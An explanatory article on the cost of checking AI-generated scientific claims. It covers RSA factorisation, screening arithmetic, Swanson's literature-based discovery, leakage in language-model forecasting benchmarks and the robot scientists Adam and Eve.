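# When AI research output can be checked cheaply: lessons from automated scientific discovery

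## What checking a research result involves and what it costs

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computers to propose scientific hypotheses and, in some systems, to run the experiments that test them. Computers have proposed hypotheses since the 1960s, when the Stanford program DENDRAL suggested molecular structures that could explain chemists' measurements. Since the 2000s, some have also operated the laboratory equipment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude, can now produce hypotheses with very little effort or expense. The hypotheses must still be checked, and the effort and expense of checking them vary enormously with the kind of claim.

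### A factorisation and a drug

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, the product of two secret primes, from a set of challenges that RSA Security published for code-breakers. In September 2026 Stephen Weis found the primes with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one graphics chip would have needed 30 years), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), contains little more than the number and its two factors, but these are enough to check the result. Anyone can multiply the factors on a laptop, which takes far less than a millisecond, and compare the product with the original number, without having to trust Weis or know how Claude did the work.

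Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260" and said little about his method. Checking the claim takes one division, which Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* described as "child's play". Finding such a factor takes far more computation. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) reports using roughly 2,700 core-years, or years of work by a single processor core, to factor the smaller RSA-250.

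Suppose that an AI system proposes a drug for a chronic disease. Each year 20% of patients with the disease get worse, and the drug, if it works, cuts that to 15%. Researchers can't confirm this by examining the molecule, so they have to give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, chosen at random. By the standard sample-size formula, they need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. After laboratory and safety tests, they must recruit those 1,800 people and follow each of them for a year, which faster computers can't shorten. Even then, the result is a statistical one about a population. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, add that ethical limits and the variability of patients also complicate clinical checks.

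This difference in checking affects which methods of discovery work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can generate huge numbers of candidates, score each with negligible effort and keep the best. This approach has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and gives only part of the answer.

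### Four questions to ask of a check

A check, or verification, is any procedure that accepts or rejects a research claim. Examples include multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorization, a laboratory assay, a clinical trial, a reviewer's reading, and a run of a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof. The cost of checking is the money, time and expert labour it takes to reach a stated confidence that a claim is true. The definition specifies a confidence level because the cost depends on it. Checking a drug, for example, costs little if a guess is enough.

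Four questions bring out most of what separates the factorisation from the drug:

1. What does one test cost, in money and in time?
2. How often does it err?
3. Does it measure the claim itself, or a proxy?
4. Is the claim new?

Spending more money does not always make a check faster. A rich laboratory can run a hundred year-long tests at once, but it still waits a year for the results. A check can also take far more expert labour than a price list suggests. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team managed to repeat 50, from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the original papers left out basic information. For example, the data needed to calculate the size of the reported effect were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

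A check can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Its false-positive rate is the share of false claims it accepts. Multiplying the RSA-896 factors in full produces neither error, but a quicker check might compare only the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Many wrong pairs would also pass this test. Rejecting true claims matters most where they are scarce. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the observation that valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one by mistake may lose an important discovery.

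A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, such as cell death in a dish for benefit to a patient. Drug development relies on proxies. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe it as a series of filters (discovery, animal and other preclinical work, clinical trials) in which researchers judge each filter by the next one, because they don't learn whether a drug helps people until the end. A discovery assay can therefore look successful for years because it agrees with animal tests, even if it has almost no correlation with benefit to patients.

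In Scannell and Bosley's mathematical model, when good drug candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the clinical outcome can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how many candidates the test can process. Screening and gene sequencing became vastly cheaper, yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley suggest that this was partly because the tests became less valid. The model cannot establish that they did, but it shows that a small loss of validity would have been enough to cancel very large gains in speed.

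Novelty is easy to forget to check, because a true claim that everybody already knew will pass every other test. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, separates validity (whether the evidence supports the claim) from novelty and significance. Novelty depends on what the field has already established, which a reader cannot learn from the claim alone. It was easy to check for RSA-896, because code-breakers keep track of which challenge numbers remain unfactored. It is harder to check for a proposed use of an old drug, because someone may have suggested that use in a forgotten article, and the article may be in a language model's training data.

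### The arithmetic of screening

Researchers with many hypotheses rarely put each one through the expensive test. They screen them with something cheap first and confirm whatever passes.

If a laboratory screens 1,000 hypotheses and the base rate (the share of proposed hypotheses that are true) is 2%, then 20 are true and 980 are false. The screen costs $10 per hypothesis, passes 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, so 16 true and 49 false hypotheses pass. About three quarters of these 65 candidates are therefore false, even though the screen's false-positive rate is only 5%. People often confuse these two figures. The 5% is a share of the 980 false hypotheses tested, while the three quarters is a share of the 65 candidates that passed.

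Confirming each candidate costs $50,000, and this example assumes that the confirmation test never errs. Screening costs $10,000 and confirming all 65 candidates costs $3.25 million, for a total of about $204,000 per true finding, of which there are 16. If the screen had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one false hypothesis would pass instead of 49, and the cost per true finding would fall to about $54,000. Real confirmation tests do err. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, estimates that a positive result from a good randomised trial of a treatment with even prior odds is true about 85% of the time.

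The general formula takes one step. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of true hypotheses that pass the screen, *f* the false-positive rate, *c* the cost of screening one hypothesis and *K* the cost of confirming one. An average hypothesis yields *ps* true findings. It costs *c* to screen, plus *K* times the probability that it passes, which is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Dividing the cost by the yield gives:

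cost per true finding = *K* + *c*/(*ps*) + *K*(1 − *p*)*f*/(*ps*)

In the example, the three terms are $50,000 for confirming the true hypothesis, $625 for screening, and about $153,000 for confirming false ones. Making the screen free would save $625, while making it more accurate could save most of the $153,000. The laboratory could pay up to about $2,400 per hypothesis for the screen with the 0.1% rate, 240 times the original price, without losing money.

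Scannell and Bosley write the same relation as odds. Each filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by *s*/*f*, here 16, so 20 to 980 becomes 16 to 49. If the laboratory repeats the $10 screen on the 65 survivors and the errors are pure chance, about 13 true and 2 or 3 false hypotheses remain. The cost per true finding drops to about $60,000, but the repeat loses three more true hypotheses. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, make this case for repeating studies in general. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently.

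Repeating an experiment helps detect only chance errors, though. If a compound kills cancer cells in a dish but doesn't help patients, it will kill the cells again when the experiment is repeated.

Ioannidis also accounts for false positives that come from bias as well as chance. By bias he means choices in design, analysis and reporting that turn negative results into positive ones. If bias converts a tenth of otherwise negative results, the effective false-positive rate in the example rises from 5% to 14.5%, and a true finding costs about $484,000.

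In a well-known objection to his paper, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but found his proof partly circular because his model allows no study to supply more than modest evidence. The formula above has a similar limitation. It treats a hypothesis that barely passes the screen the same as one that passes easily, though a sensible laboratory would distinguish between them.

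### More hypotheses, same laboratory

Suppose an AI system now supplies 10,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000, equally good on average, while the laboratory can still afford only 65 confirmations. The screen passes 650, of which 160 are true. If the laboratory picks 65 of them at random, it finds about 16 true ones, the same as before. About 144 true hypotheses remain untested, and screening costs $90,000 more. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the same will happen across science, with the backlog moving to the laboratory as the cost of another hypothesis approaches zero and the cost of physical tests stays the same.

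Picking at random is the pessimistic case. Suppose the screen gives each hypothesis a score, and the scores of true and false hypotheses form two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce the 80% and 5% above. Then the 65 highest scorers out of 10,000 would include about 55 true ones. Having more hypotheses helps when the top of the ranking is trustworthy, but if the score is a proxy, hypotheses that score well for the wrong reason should also be expected there.

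A fall in the base rate does more damage. The table shows the results for 1,000 hypotheses, with the other costs and rates unchanged.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Expected number that pass | True among them | Cost per true finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 65 | 16 | $204,000 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 17 | 16 | $54,000 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 51.5 | 1.6 | $1.6 million |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.6 | 1.6 | $87,000 |

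One reason to expect such a fall is Ma's argument that the labour of producing a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter, since few people would spend months on an idea they thought hopeless, and that AI has weakened this filter without making verification much easier. Suppose the original 1,000 hypotheses came from specialists, and a machine adds 9,000 with a base rate of 0.2%. If nobody can tell the two sets apart, 65 random confirmations among those that pass will turn up about 4 true findings, compared with 16 if the laboratory had ignored the machine and used only the specialists' list.

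When a search tests many hypotheses and very few are true, a positive result is still very likely to be false. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten are real. With a 60% chance of detecting each real link and the usual 5% significance threshold, a variant that just passes has about a 0.12% chance of being truly linked to the disease. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) opens with a similar case, an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight and gets roughly 100 significant results even if every hypothesis is false.

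The remedy is a stricter screen, but that takes more effort. To keep the same share of true hypotheses among those that pass, the false-positive rate has to fall about as fast as the base rate does. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of the limits of AI discovery, uses a simple model in which the false-positive rate falls as a power of the computation used for each check. If doubling the computation halves the false-positive rate, a tenfold drop in the base rate requires ten times as much computation per hypothesis. If halving the false-positive rate takes four times the computation, the same drop requires a hundred times as much. Some screens do not improve with any amount of extra computation, because their errors come from the proxy they use.

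### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. One researcher might train a model to stop flattering its users, while another looks inside a model for signs that it is concealing something. AI developers want to automate this work because few people can do it and the systems being studied improve quickly, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a capable model at once. People disagree about whether to delegate the work this way, and much of the disagreement is about checking the results. A computer can count how often a model flatters people on a fixed set of questions for a few dollars. But developers also want to know how the model will behave in situations they never tested, including ones where it has more power than it had in the test. The count is only a proxy for that behavior,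 and nobody has a check equivalent to confirming a factorization by multiplying the factors.

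## Ideas drawn from the published literature and how they were tested

Medicine has a forty-year record of hypotheses that took little effort to produce and a great deal to check. The record begins in 1986, when Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for a circulatory disorder after reading the titles of journal articles, without seeing patients or running experiments. He was looking for what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning facts that are all in print but so scattered that nobody has put them together. Researchers now call the search for it literature-based discovery, and computers do most of the reading.

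### Fish oil and magnesium

Suppose one set of articles reports that A affects B, and another set, by specialists in a different field, reports that B affects C. If no article connects A with C, then "A affects C" is a hypothesis that could be drawn from the published literature but hasn't been. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes how Swanson looked for such gaps. He searched the medical database MEDLINE for article titles on two subjects and listed the terms that occurred in both sets as candidates for B. Experts then reviewed the list and picked out the links that made medical sense.

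Raynaud's syndrome makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up in the cold, cutting off blood flow. As Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019) recount in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson noticed that people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together easily. Elsewhere he read that fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid, which reduces both. The articles on fish oil and Raynaud's did not mention or cite each other. Swanson's hypothesis was that fish oil (A) would help people with Raynaud's (C) by reducing blood viscosity (B), with platelet clumping as a second link.

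His next case, in 1988, connected magnesium to migraine through eleven separate links. For example, drugs that block calcium channels prevent some migraines, and magnesium is a natural calcium-channel blocker. Magnesium also inhibits spreading depression, a wave of disturbed electrical activity that crosses the brain in some attacks.

Moreau (2023) points out in *Literature-based discovery* that Swanson suffered from both of the diseases he chose, and asks how much the discoveries owe to that. A patient looking for his own cure may well bring knowledge and persistence that the written procedure leaves out.

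### What the trials found

Researchers at Albany Medical College, working independently of Swanson, soon tried fish oil on patients. In a double-blind trial, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*) randomly assigned 32 people to fish oil or an olive oil placebo. Everyone took twelve capsules a day, and the fish oil capsules supplied a daily total of 3.96 g of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 g of a related fatty acid. Both groups took olive oil for the last five weeks. The team examined the patients at the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks. They measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, in room air and in water baths from 40°C down to 10°C, and used a stopwatch to time how long blood flow in a finger took to stop.

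In the fish-oil group, the median time to an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. Among the primary patients who had an attack at the first visit, 5 of the 11 on fish oil no longer had one at the 6- or 12-week visit, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Finger blood pressure in the coldest bath was 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil.

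These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. DiGiacomo and his co-authors give a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9. Fisher's exact test, a usual choice for counts this small, gives about 0.16. If fish oil had no effect, a difference at least this large would therefore occur by chance about one time in six. The trial also used attacks triggered in a laboratory, which are a proxy for the attacks patients have in daily life.

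In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his method. The trial does support the fish-oil hypothesis, at least for primary Raynaud's, but it is much weaker evidence for the method, because one success means little without knowing how many of the method's other hypotheses failed. Nearly thirty years later, in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) described the fish-oil link as verified, still citing only this trial of 32 people as evidence.

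Doctors have tested magnesium far more often, and still disagree. Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium and Migraine*, found eight reviews and meta-analyses of the trials. Most reported some significant benefit, but three found no clear benefit. For oral magnesium taken to prevent attacks, a 2016 meta-analysis of ten trials found that it reduced their frequency and intensity, while a 2019 meta-analysis concluded that the evidence was too limited to tell. A 2024 meta-analysis was favourable again, but the trials it pooled differed widely.

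The evidence for injecting magnesium during an attack looks better, with good results in ten of twelve studies. But the studies are small, and Dominguez and colleagues' own table lists one of the ten as a case-control study, not a randomised trial. Writing 37 years after Swanson's article, they judge magnesium a possible treatment and ask for larger, standardised trials.

### A billion candidate links

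Swanson published a handful of links, each of which he had judged himself. A computer can follow every link it finds. Preiss and Stevenson count over 92,000 different words in the titles of PubMed articles up to 2005, and more than 561,000 pairs of words that share a title. Chaining these pairs through words they have in common produces far more pairs.

To test how many of the resulting hypotheses later appeared in the literature, researchers used a database of relations such as "X treats Y", which software had extracted from medical abstracts. From everything published through 2005, they generated every pair of terms that were linked to the same third term but not to each other, then looked for those pairs in abstracts from 2006 to 2015. They also tried several filters, because many links run through words like "patient" or "week" that connect to almost everything.

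| Filter | Candidate links | Of these, in print by 2015 | Share | Candidates per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged | 1,049 million | 526,363 | 0.05% | 11,131 |
| Unhelpful categories of term also removed | 387 million | 268,327 | 0.07% | 6,099 |
| Links between highly connected terms also removed | 131 million | 213,193 | 0.16% | 2,232 |

Even with the strictest filter, a researcher would have to go through about 615 candidates to find one that reached print within ten years. The filter keeps only about 41% of the links that later appeared, along with about 12% of the others, so it improves the odds roughly threefold, compared with sixteenfold for the hypothetical $10 laboratory screen. If the system may link terms through two intermediate terms as well as one, the list with only synonyms merged grows from about 1 billion candidates to 3.7 billion.

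Preiss and Stevenson give two reasons why these shares look worse than they should. Some of the links may be true but undiscovered, and others may be so obvious that no one bothered to publish them. Both points are fair, and they mean that we can learn little about a hypothesis from its absence in the literature.

### How the field scores its systems

No one has a list of the discoveries waiting to be made, so developers usually test whether a new system is better by having it replicate a known one. They give the system only the articles from before that discovery, say those up to 1985, and check how high the discovery ranks in its list of suggestions. According to Bekhuis, developers chose Swanson's findings as targets because clinical researchers had confirmed much of his work and because nobody had agreed on any other standard.

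Developers tend to test their systems on the same few discoveries. Thilakaratne and colleagues reviewed 176 papers and list only twelve replicated discoveries, with those involving magnesium and fish oil among the most popular. Developers know the answers in advance and can adjust a system until it finds them. Arrowsmith, the program Swanson wrote with the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser, replicated some of the discoveries but failed to recover Swanson's own link between the amino acid arginine and the growth factor somatomedin C. Tyagin and Safro (2024) note in *Dyport* that some developers have even trained their systems on articles published after the discovery, so the systems could look up the answer.

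A system can also find a correct link through irrelevant terms. One of Preiss and Stevenson's runs reproduced the field's most famous discovery, the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, but the two connecting terms were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A developer who checked only whether the link appeared would have counted this as a success. When the researchers filtered out such terms, the link usually disappeared from the results.

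Time-slicing, the method behind the table above, avoids the shortage of targets. The developer picks a cut-off date, runs the system on the earlier literature and counts how many of its suggestions appear in later work. This gives thousands of test cases that nobody selected by hand. But the test needs an automatic rule for what counts as a discovery, and the common rule is that two terms appear in the same article for the first time. Moreau gives examples of pairs that meet this rule in MEDLINE, including "Ebolavirus" with "professional burnout" and "Alzheimer's disease" with "elderly". A system earns credit for predicting either pair, so its score mostly reflects how well it predicts which terms will appear together.

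Time-slicing can also count a correct prediction as an error. Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*, mention the complaint that the method cannot distinguish a wrong discovery from a new one. If a system had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's in 1975 and its developers had checked the proposal only against papers published by 1985, they would have marked it as an error. This problem is worst for the most original suggestions, because they take the longest for anyone to test.

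Tyagin and Safro tried to improve the method by keeping only pairs that also appear in databases curated by biologists, which removes most of the accidental ones, and weighting each pair by its importance. Their measure of importance combines citations, the pair's position in the network of known links, and how much it helps a model predict the next year's links. A system can no longer score well by predicting only trivial pairs. However, its developers still have to wait for later publications to check its predictions against, and a true idea that nobody pursues still counts against the system.

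Experts can judge a suggestion immediately. In most such evaluations, one or two specialists look through part of the output. This is slow and expensive, and the results depend on who does the rating, as with any human rating of research ideas. Crichton and colleagues add that experts produce an accurate list of discoveries but miss many. Laboratory experiments provide stronger evidence, but only about the suggestions that somebody tests. Thilakaratne and colleagues observe that researchers usually pick the most promising candidate from the top of the list, so its success is not evidence of how good the rest are.

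### Discoveries that were already in print

None of these methods reliably checks whether an idea is new. In 2006, Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt published three discoveries, about Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia, as examples of what their system LitLinker could do with literature published before 2004. Ronald Kostoff, a specialist in text mining, later searched literature from the same period using their terms. For Alzheimer's and migraine he found several papers that already made the connection, and for schizophrenia he found a patent.

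Kostoff (2008), in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, explains how old knowledge can look like a discovery. LitLinker kept the computation manageable by using the subject headings that librarians assign to articles, about 22,500 in all, instead of the articles' text. Librarians sometimes leave out a heading, and the system then misses a link that is plain in the text. A few omissions hardly matter for most purposes, but here one is enough to make a known link appear new.

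Kostoff found the same fault in another team's proposals for curcumin, a component of turmeric. Their system suggested it for multiple sclerosis, inflammatory bowel disease and eye disorders. Papers from 2002 had already proposed the first two uses, and eye drops containing curcumin had been on sale since the 1990s. More than 2,300 papers dealt with curcumin, and over a fifth of them dealt with its effect on inflammation, so Kostoff thought it unlikely that researchers had overlooked a major inflammatory disease.

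Other proposals may have been absent from the literature because they were bad ideas. One system suggested insulin for Huntington's disease because both Huntington's and diabetes involve low insulin. A Huntington's expert told Kostoff that the patients have trouble releasing insulin rather than a lack of it, and that there was no reason to expect the treatment to work. Another system proposed chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, for an enlarged heart because the drug and the condition shared so many associations in the literature. Chlorpromazine has a long record of harmful effects on the heart, which could produce such associations. The developers had shown that the drug reduced the condition in mice, but two specialists told Kostoff that this was not enough to justify pursuing it in people.

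He recommends searching the target literature, then the citations, then the patents, and finally asking experts on both sides of the proposed link. These checks can take far longer than generating the idea, and they don't always settle whether it is new. Papers from the late 1970s had discussed fish oil for thrombosis and vascular disease, and many hospitals class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. Whether Swanson's original discovery was new therefore depends on how broadly one defines the subject.

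Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz (2007) published a reply, *Response to "Validating discovery in literature-based discovery"*, in the same journal issue as Kostoff's criticism. Moreau, writing sixteen years later, treats Kostoff's finding as established. He is troubled that neither the developers nor, presumably, the journal's reviewers had noticed it, and he thinks this shows that the field has never settled what it means by a discovery.

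### "Built on sand"

Moreau argues that the whole field is "built on sand" because it lacks a sound way to evaluate its results. He says nobody would accept a clinical study of a few patients as conclusive, yet journals accept a new discovery system that has rediscovered two or three old findings, because earlier papers in good journals did the same. He wants editors to require time-slicing for now, despite its faults, while the field builds a large set of real, expert-labelled discoveries. Cuffy and McInnes (2025) still build their study, *Predicting implicit concept embeddings for singular relationship discovery replication*, on replicating known discoveries.

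Four practitioners had already made the case for the field in an essay for the OECD. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the main research groups, and report that experiments have confirmed some of them. Biomedical researchers outside the field have used Arrowsmith in their own work. The four also credit literature-based discovery with the strategy behind drug repurposing (the search for new uses of existing drugs), which now often relies on large graphs of medical knowledge.

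They concede that few biomedical researchers use the tools, partly because the software is awkward and its developers publish where biologists don't look. They also describe a trade-off that no software will remove, which is that the further a hypothesis departs from what people already know, the more interesting it is and the less likely to be true. For example, if one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar steroid probably does too, but people can think of that without a computer.

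Smalheiser and colleagues show that the method can work, but not how often, which is what Moreau wants to know. "Some" of 25 is not a success rate, and people had picked those 25 from enormous lists before publishing them. The confirmed cases show that an expert with a good tool can find something worthwhile, as Swanson had already done with a list of titles. They don't show how far anyone should trust a suggestion that no expert has looked at.

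### Asking language models to predict later findings

Language models have revived time-slicing. A researcher asks a model to predict a finding that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. This is a held-out test, meaning that the data used to score the system's answers are kept from it. But models train on much of the internet, and if the answer has leaked into the training data, the test measures memory rather than prediction.

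Telling a model to forget does not reliably stop it from using what it knows. *ExAnte* (2025) tests this by giving models a topic in computer science and a date, asking for notable papers, and counting those that came out after the date. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) cites two other studies in which such instructions failed.

Another precaution is to rewrite the source so that the question doesn't contain the answer. *Before the Action* (2026) presents 988 cases, each made from a finished expert document by keeping only the facts available before the conclusion and hiding the conclusion and its evidence. A model trained on the original document could still reproduce its conclusion.

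The safest precaution is to use only recent findings, but newer models may have been trained on them. *ResearchBench* (2025) drew its hypotheses from papers published from 2024 onward, which was reasonable at the time. By mid-2026 some models had training data up to June of that year, so the benchmark now needs the newer papers its authors planned to keep adding. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of gene-editing experiments, has 334 test cases from after 2021. Models had probably read many of the source papers, so its authors added a cleaner set of 19 experiments from after September 2025.

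Evidence on how much leakage inflates scores is mixed. In *InquiTree* (2026), every model but one did worse on papers published after its cutoff. *InquiTree* concludes that models struggle with new problems, but the same drop would appear if memorization had inflated the scores on earlier papers. *PreScience* (2026) found almost no difference between papers from before and after the cutoff. The score for predicting a paper's contribution fell from 5.71 to 5.60 for GPT-5.2 and rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, *PreScience* compared only the month before the cutoff with the month after, and papers from the month before had had little time to be quoted and discussed elsewhere.

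*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to predict which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark. The developer of its main model, Qwen3, has not published a training cutoff, so the researchers could not use dates to rule out recall. They consider it implausible that a model could cheat by remembering comparisons across 1,918 leaderboards. Small models also did worse than chance before the researchers trained them for the task. This is decent evidence against simple recall.

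*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and six models, all now superseded. Given four possible mechanisms for an advance, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79% of the time for advances after its cutoff and 83% for those before. Asked whether an advance would happen at all, it was right 49% of the time for advances after the cutoff and 50% for those before. Answering "no" to all of these yes-or-no questions would have scored 57%.

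The model scored no better than chance even on events it could have read about, so leakage can't explain the score. The questions may be part of the explanation, because many are altered versions of a real finding. One is, in effect, whether researchers will show that a certain kind of drug has some effect in mice *without* strengthening opioid pain relief, when the source paper found that it did strengthen it. "No" is counted as correct because of that one paper, which raises the old problem of telling a wrong prediction from one that nobody has reported yet.

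Li and colleagues took more care than most to exclude findings that the models might already know or be able to guess. They began with 404,019 records that became public between July and September 2026, after the cutoff of every model they tested, and narrowed them to 2,131 studies of existing data with a single claim they could score. They then asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to guess each study's result from the research question alone. They discarded the findings it guessed correctly, and further exclusions left 25 tasks.

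In these tasks an AI agent finds public data, analyses them and reports an answer, using search tools that return only older records. The best models matched about 95% of the published findings. Without data or tools, the eight models still matched between 24% and 51%, even though the researchers had tried to remove findings that could be guessed. A match means only that the agent agrees with the paper, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty analysis can reach the published number and a sound one can miss it.

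The guesses used for filtering came from GPT-6 Sol, which got the direction and significance right for 83% of the findings that reported an effect but only 16% of those that reported none. For the findings with an effect, it usually stated that it did not know the result. About 94% of the findings in this comparison were positive, so a model that predicts an effect every time will look like a good forecaster.

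Someone deciding which hypotheses to test needs the opposite skill of recognizing the ones that will fail, since the savings come from not testing those. GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect in 61% of the studies that found none. If those rates held, using it to screen hypotheses would raise the odds that a tested one shows a significant effect by a factor of about 1.4. That estimate rests on only about a hundred null results, because few of the 2,131 studies reported one.

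## Robots that test their own hypotheses

The developer of a literature-search system has to wait for someone else to test the system's suggestions. A team at Aberystwyth University in Wales, led by the computer scientist Ross King, built a machine called Adam that could test its own hypotheses. Adam started up at the end of 2005 and consisted of a freezer, incubators, measuring instruments and three robot arms. Its software proposed a hypothesis, carried out the experiment, read the result and used it in the next round, a cycle engineers call a closed loop. Later laboratories have run similar loops with far more powerful software, and some of their results have held up much better than others.

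### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must have certain enzymes (proteins that drive chemical reactions) because it carries out the reactions, but they didn't know which genes encode some of them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for these genes. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, to find the enzymes with no known gene. For each one, it looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Every match became a hypothesis, such as "the gene YER152C encodes the enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase".

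Adam then used the model to design an experiment. If the hypothesis is right, yeast without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain nutrients. The robot took the strain lacking the gene out of the freezer and grew it alongside normal yeast, each with and without such a nutrient. At least every half hour, it measured how cloudy each sample had become, which shows how much the yeast has grown. A program then tried to tell the two strains apart by how the nutrient had changed their growth, and estimated how often it would do as well with randomly shuffled strain labels.

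Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its makers counted 12 of the hypotheses as new and confirmed. They called a hypothesis confirmed if shuffled labels would do as well less than 5% of the time, and new if they had found no earlier evidence for the gene's role. Six of the other eight already had strong support in the literature, and Adam had proposed them only because its database was incomplete. Of the remaining two, one missed the 5% threshold and the other passed it but was probably wrong.

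The six rediscoveries accidentally tested the method, because Adam didn't have the answers. Five of the six passed the threshold, which is decent evidence that the experiments could detect a real link.

A change in growth is only indirect evidence that a gene encodes a particular enzyme. To test this more directly, King's team purified the proteins from three of the genes by hand and found that all three catalyzed the reaction in a test tube. But the three genes were candidates for the same enzyme, and one of them was among the six with earlier support, so only two of the 12 new findings received this stronger check.

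With 20 tests and a 5% threshold, one false positive would be no surprise, but 13 of the 20 results had probabilities below one in a thousand, and the probable mistake was among those 13. After tests with 11 nutrients, Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase. Sparkes and colleagues explain that the gene makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, so removing it could change the yeast's growth whether or not the gene has anything to do with glutaminase. Adam's model left out this kind of regulation, so the software could not consider that explanation. The gene may do both jobs, and some evidence suggests that it does. Repeating the growth experiment would only have strengthened the apparent support for Adam's conclusion.

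Several features of the problem made Adam's hypotheses easy to check. Yeast is tiny and multiplies quickly, so the robot could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and each took about four days. A plate reader measures cloudiness without human interpretation. The freezer already held thousands of strains. Every hypothesis had the same simple form, so software could predict what should happen if it was true. Few scientific questions have all these advantages, and King's team described the knowledge Adam produced as modest.

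### Eve, from new drugs to old claims

King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, replaced a yeast enzyme with a malaria parasite's version in one strain and the human version in another. A promising compound should stop the first strain from growing without affecting the second. Building such a test took about a month of one person's work and $15,000, and Eve could then try more than 10,000 compounds a day. Eve also retested its hits, fitted a statistical model of which chemical structures worked, and used it to choose the next 64 compounds.

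One of the hits was TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug. In separate enzyme tests, the enzyme from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* was about 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human enzyme. Other researchers had already found that TNP-470 and similar compounds act against a related parasite, including in mice, but Eve identified a second way the drug might work. Williams and colleagues state that the yeast is a stand-in for a parasite inside a patient, and that a compound that spares the yeast could still poison human cells in some other way.

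Researchers later used Eve to check other people's published claims. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, ran text-mining software over 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted about 35,925 statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene. They kept only the 74 statements (0.2%) in which the gene matters in two models of breast cancer and the compound is a cancer treatment or common dietary supplement that they could buy.

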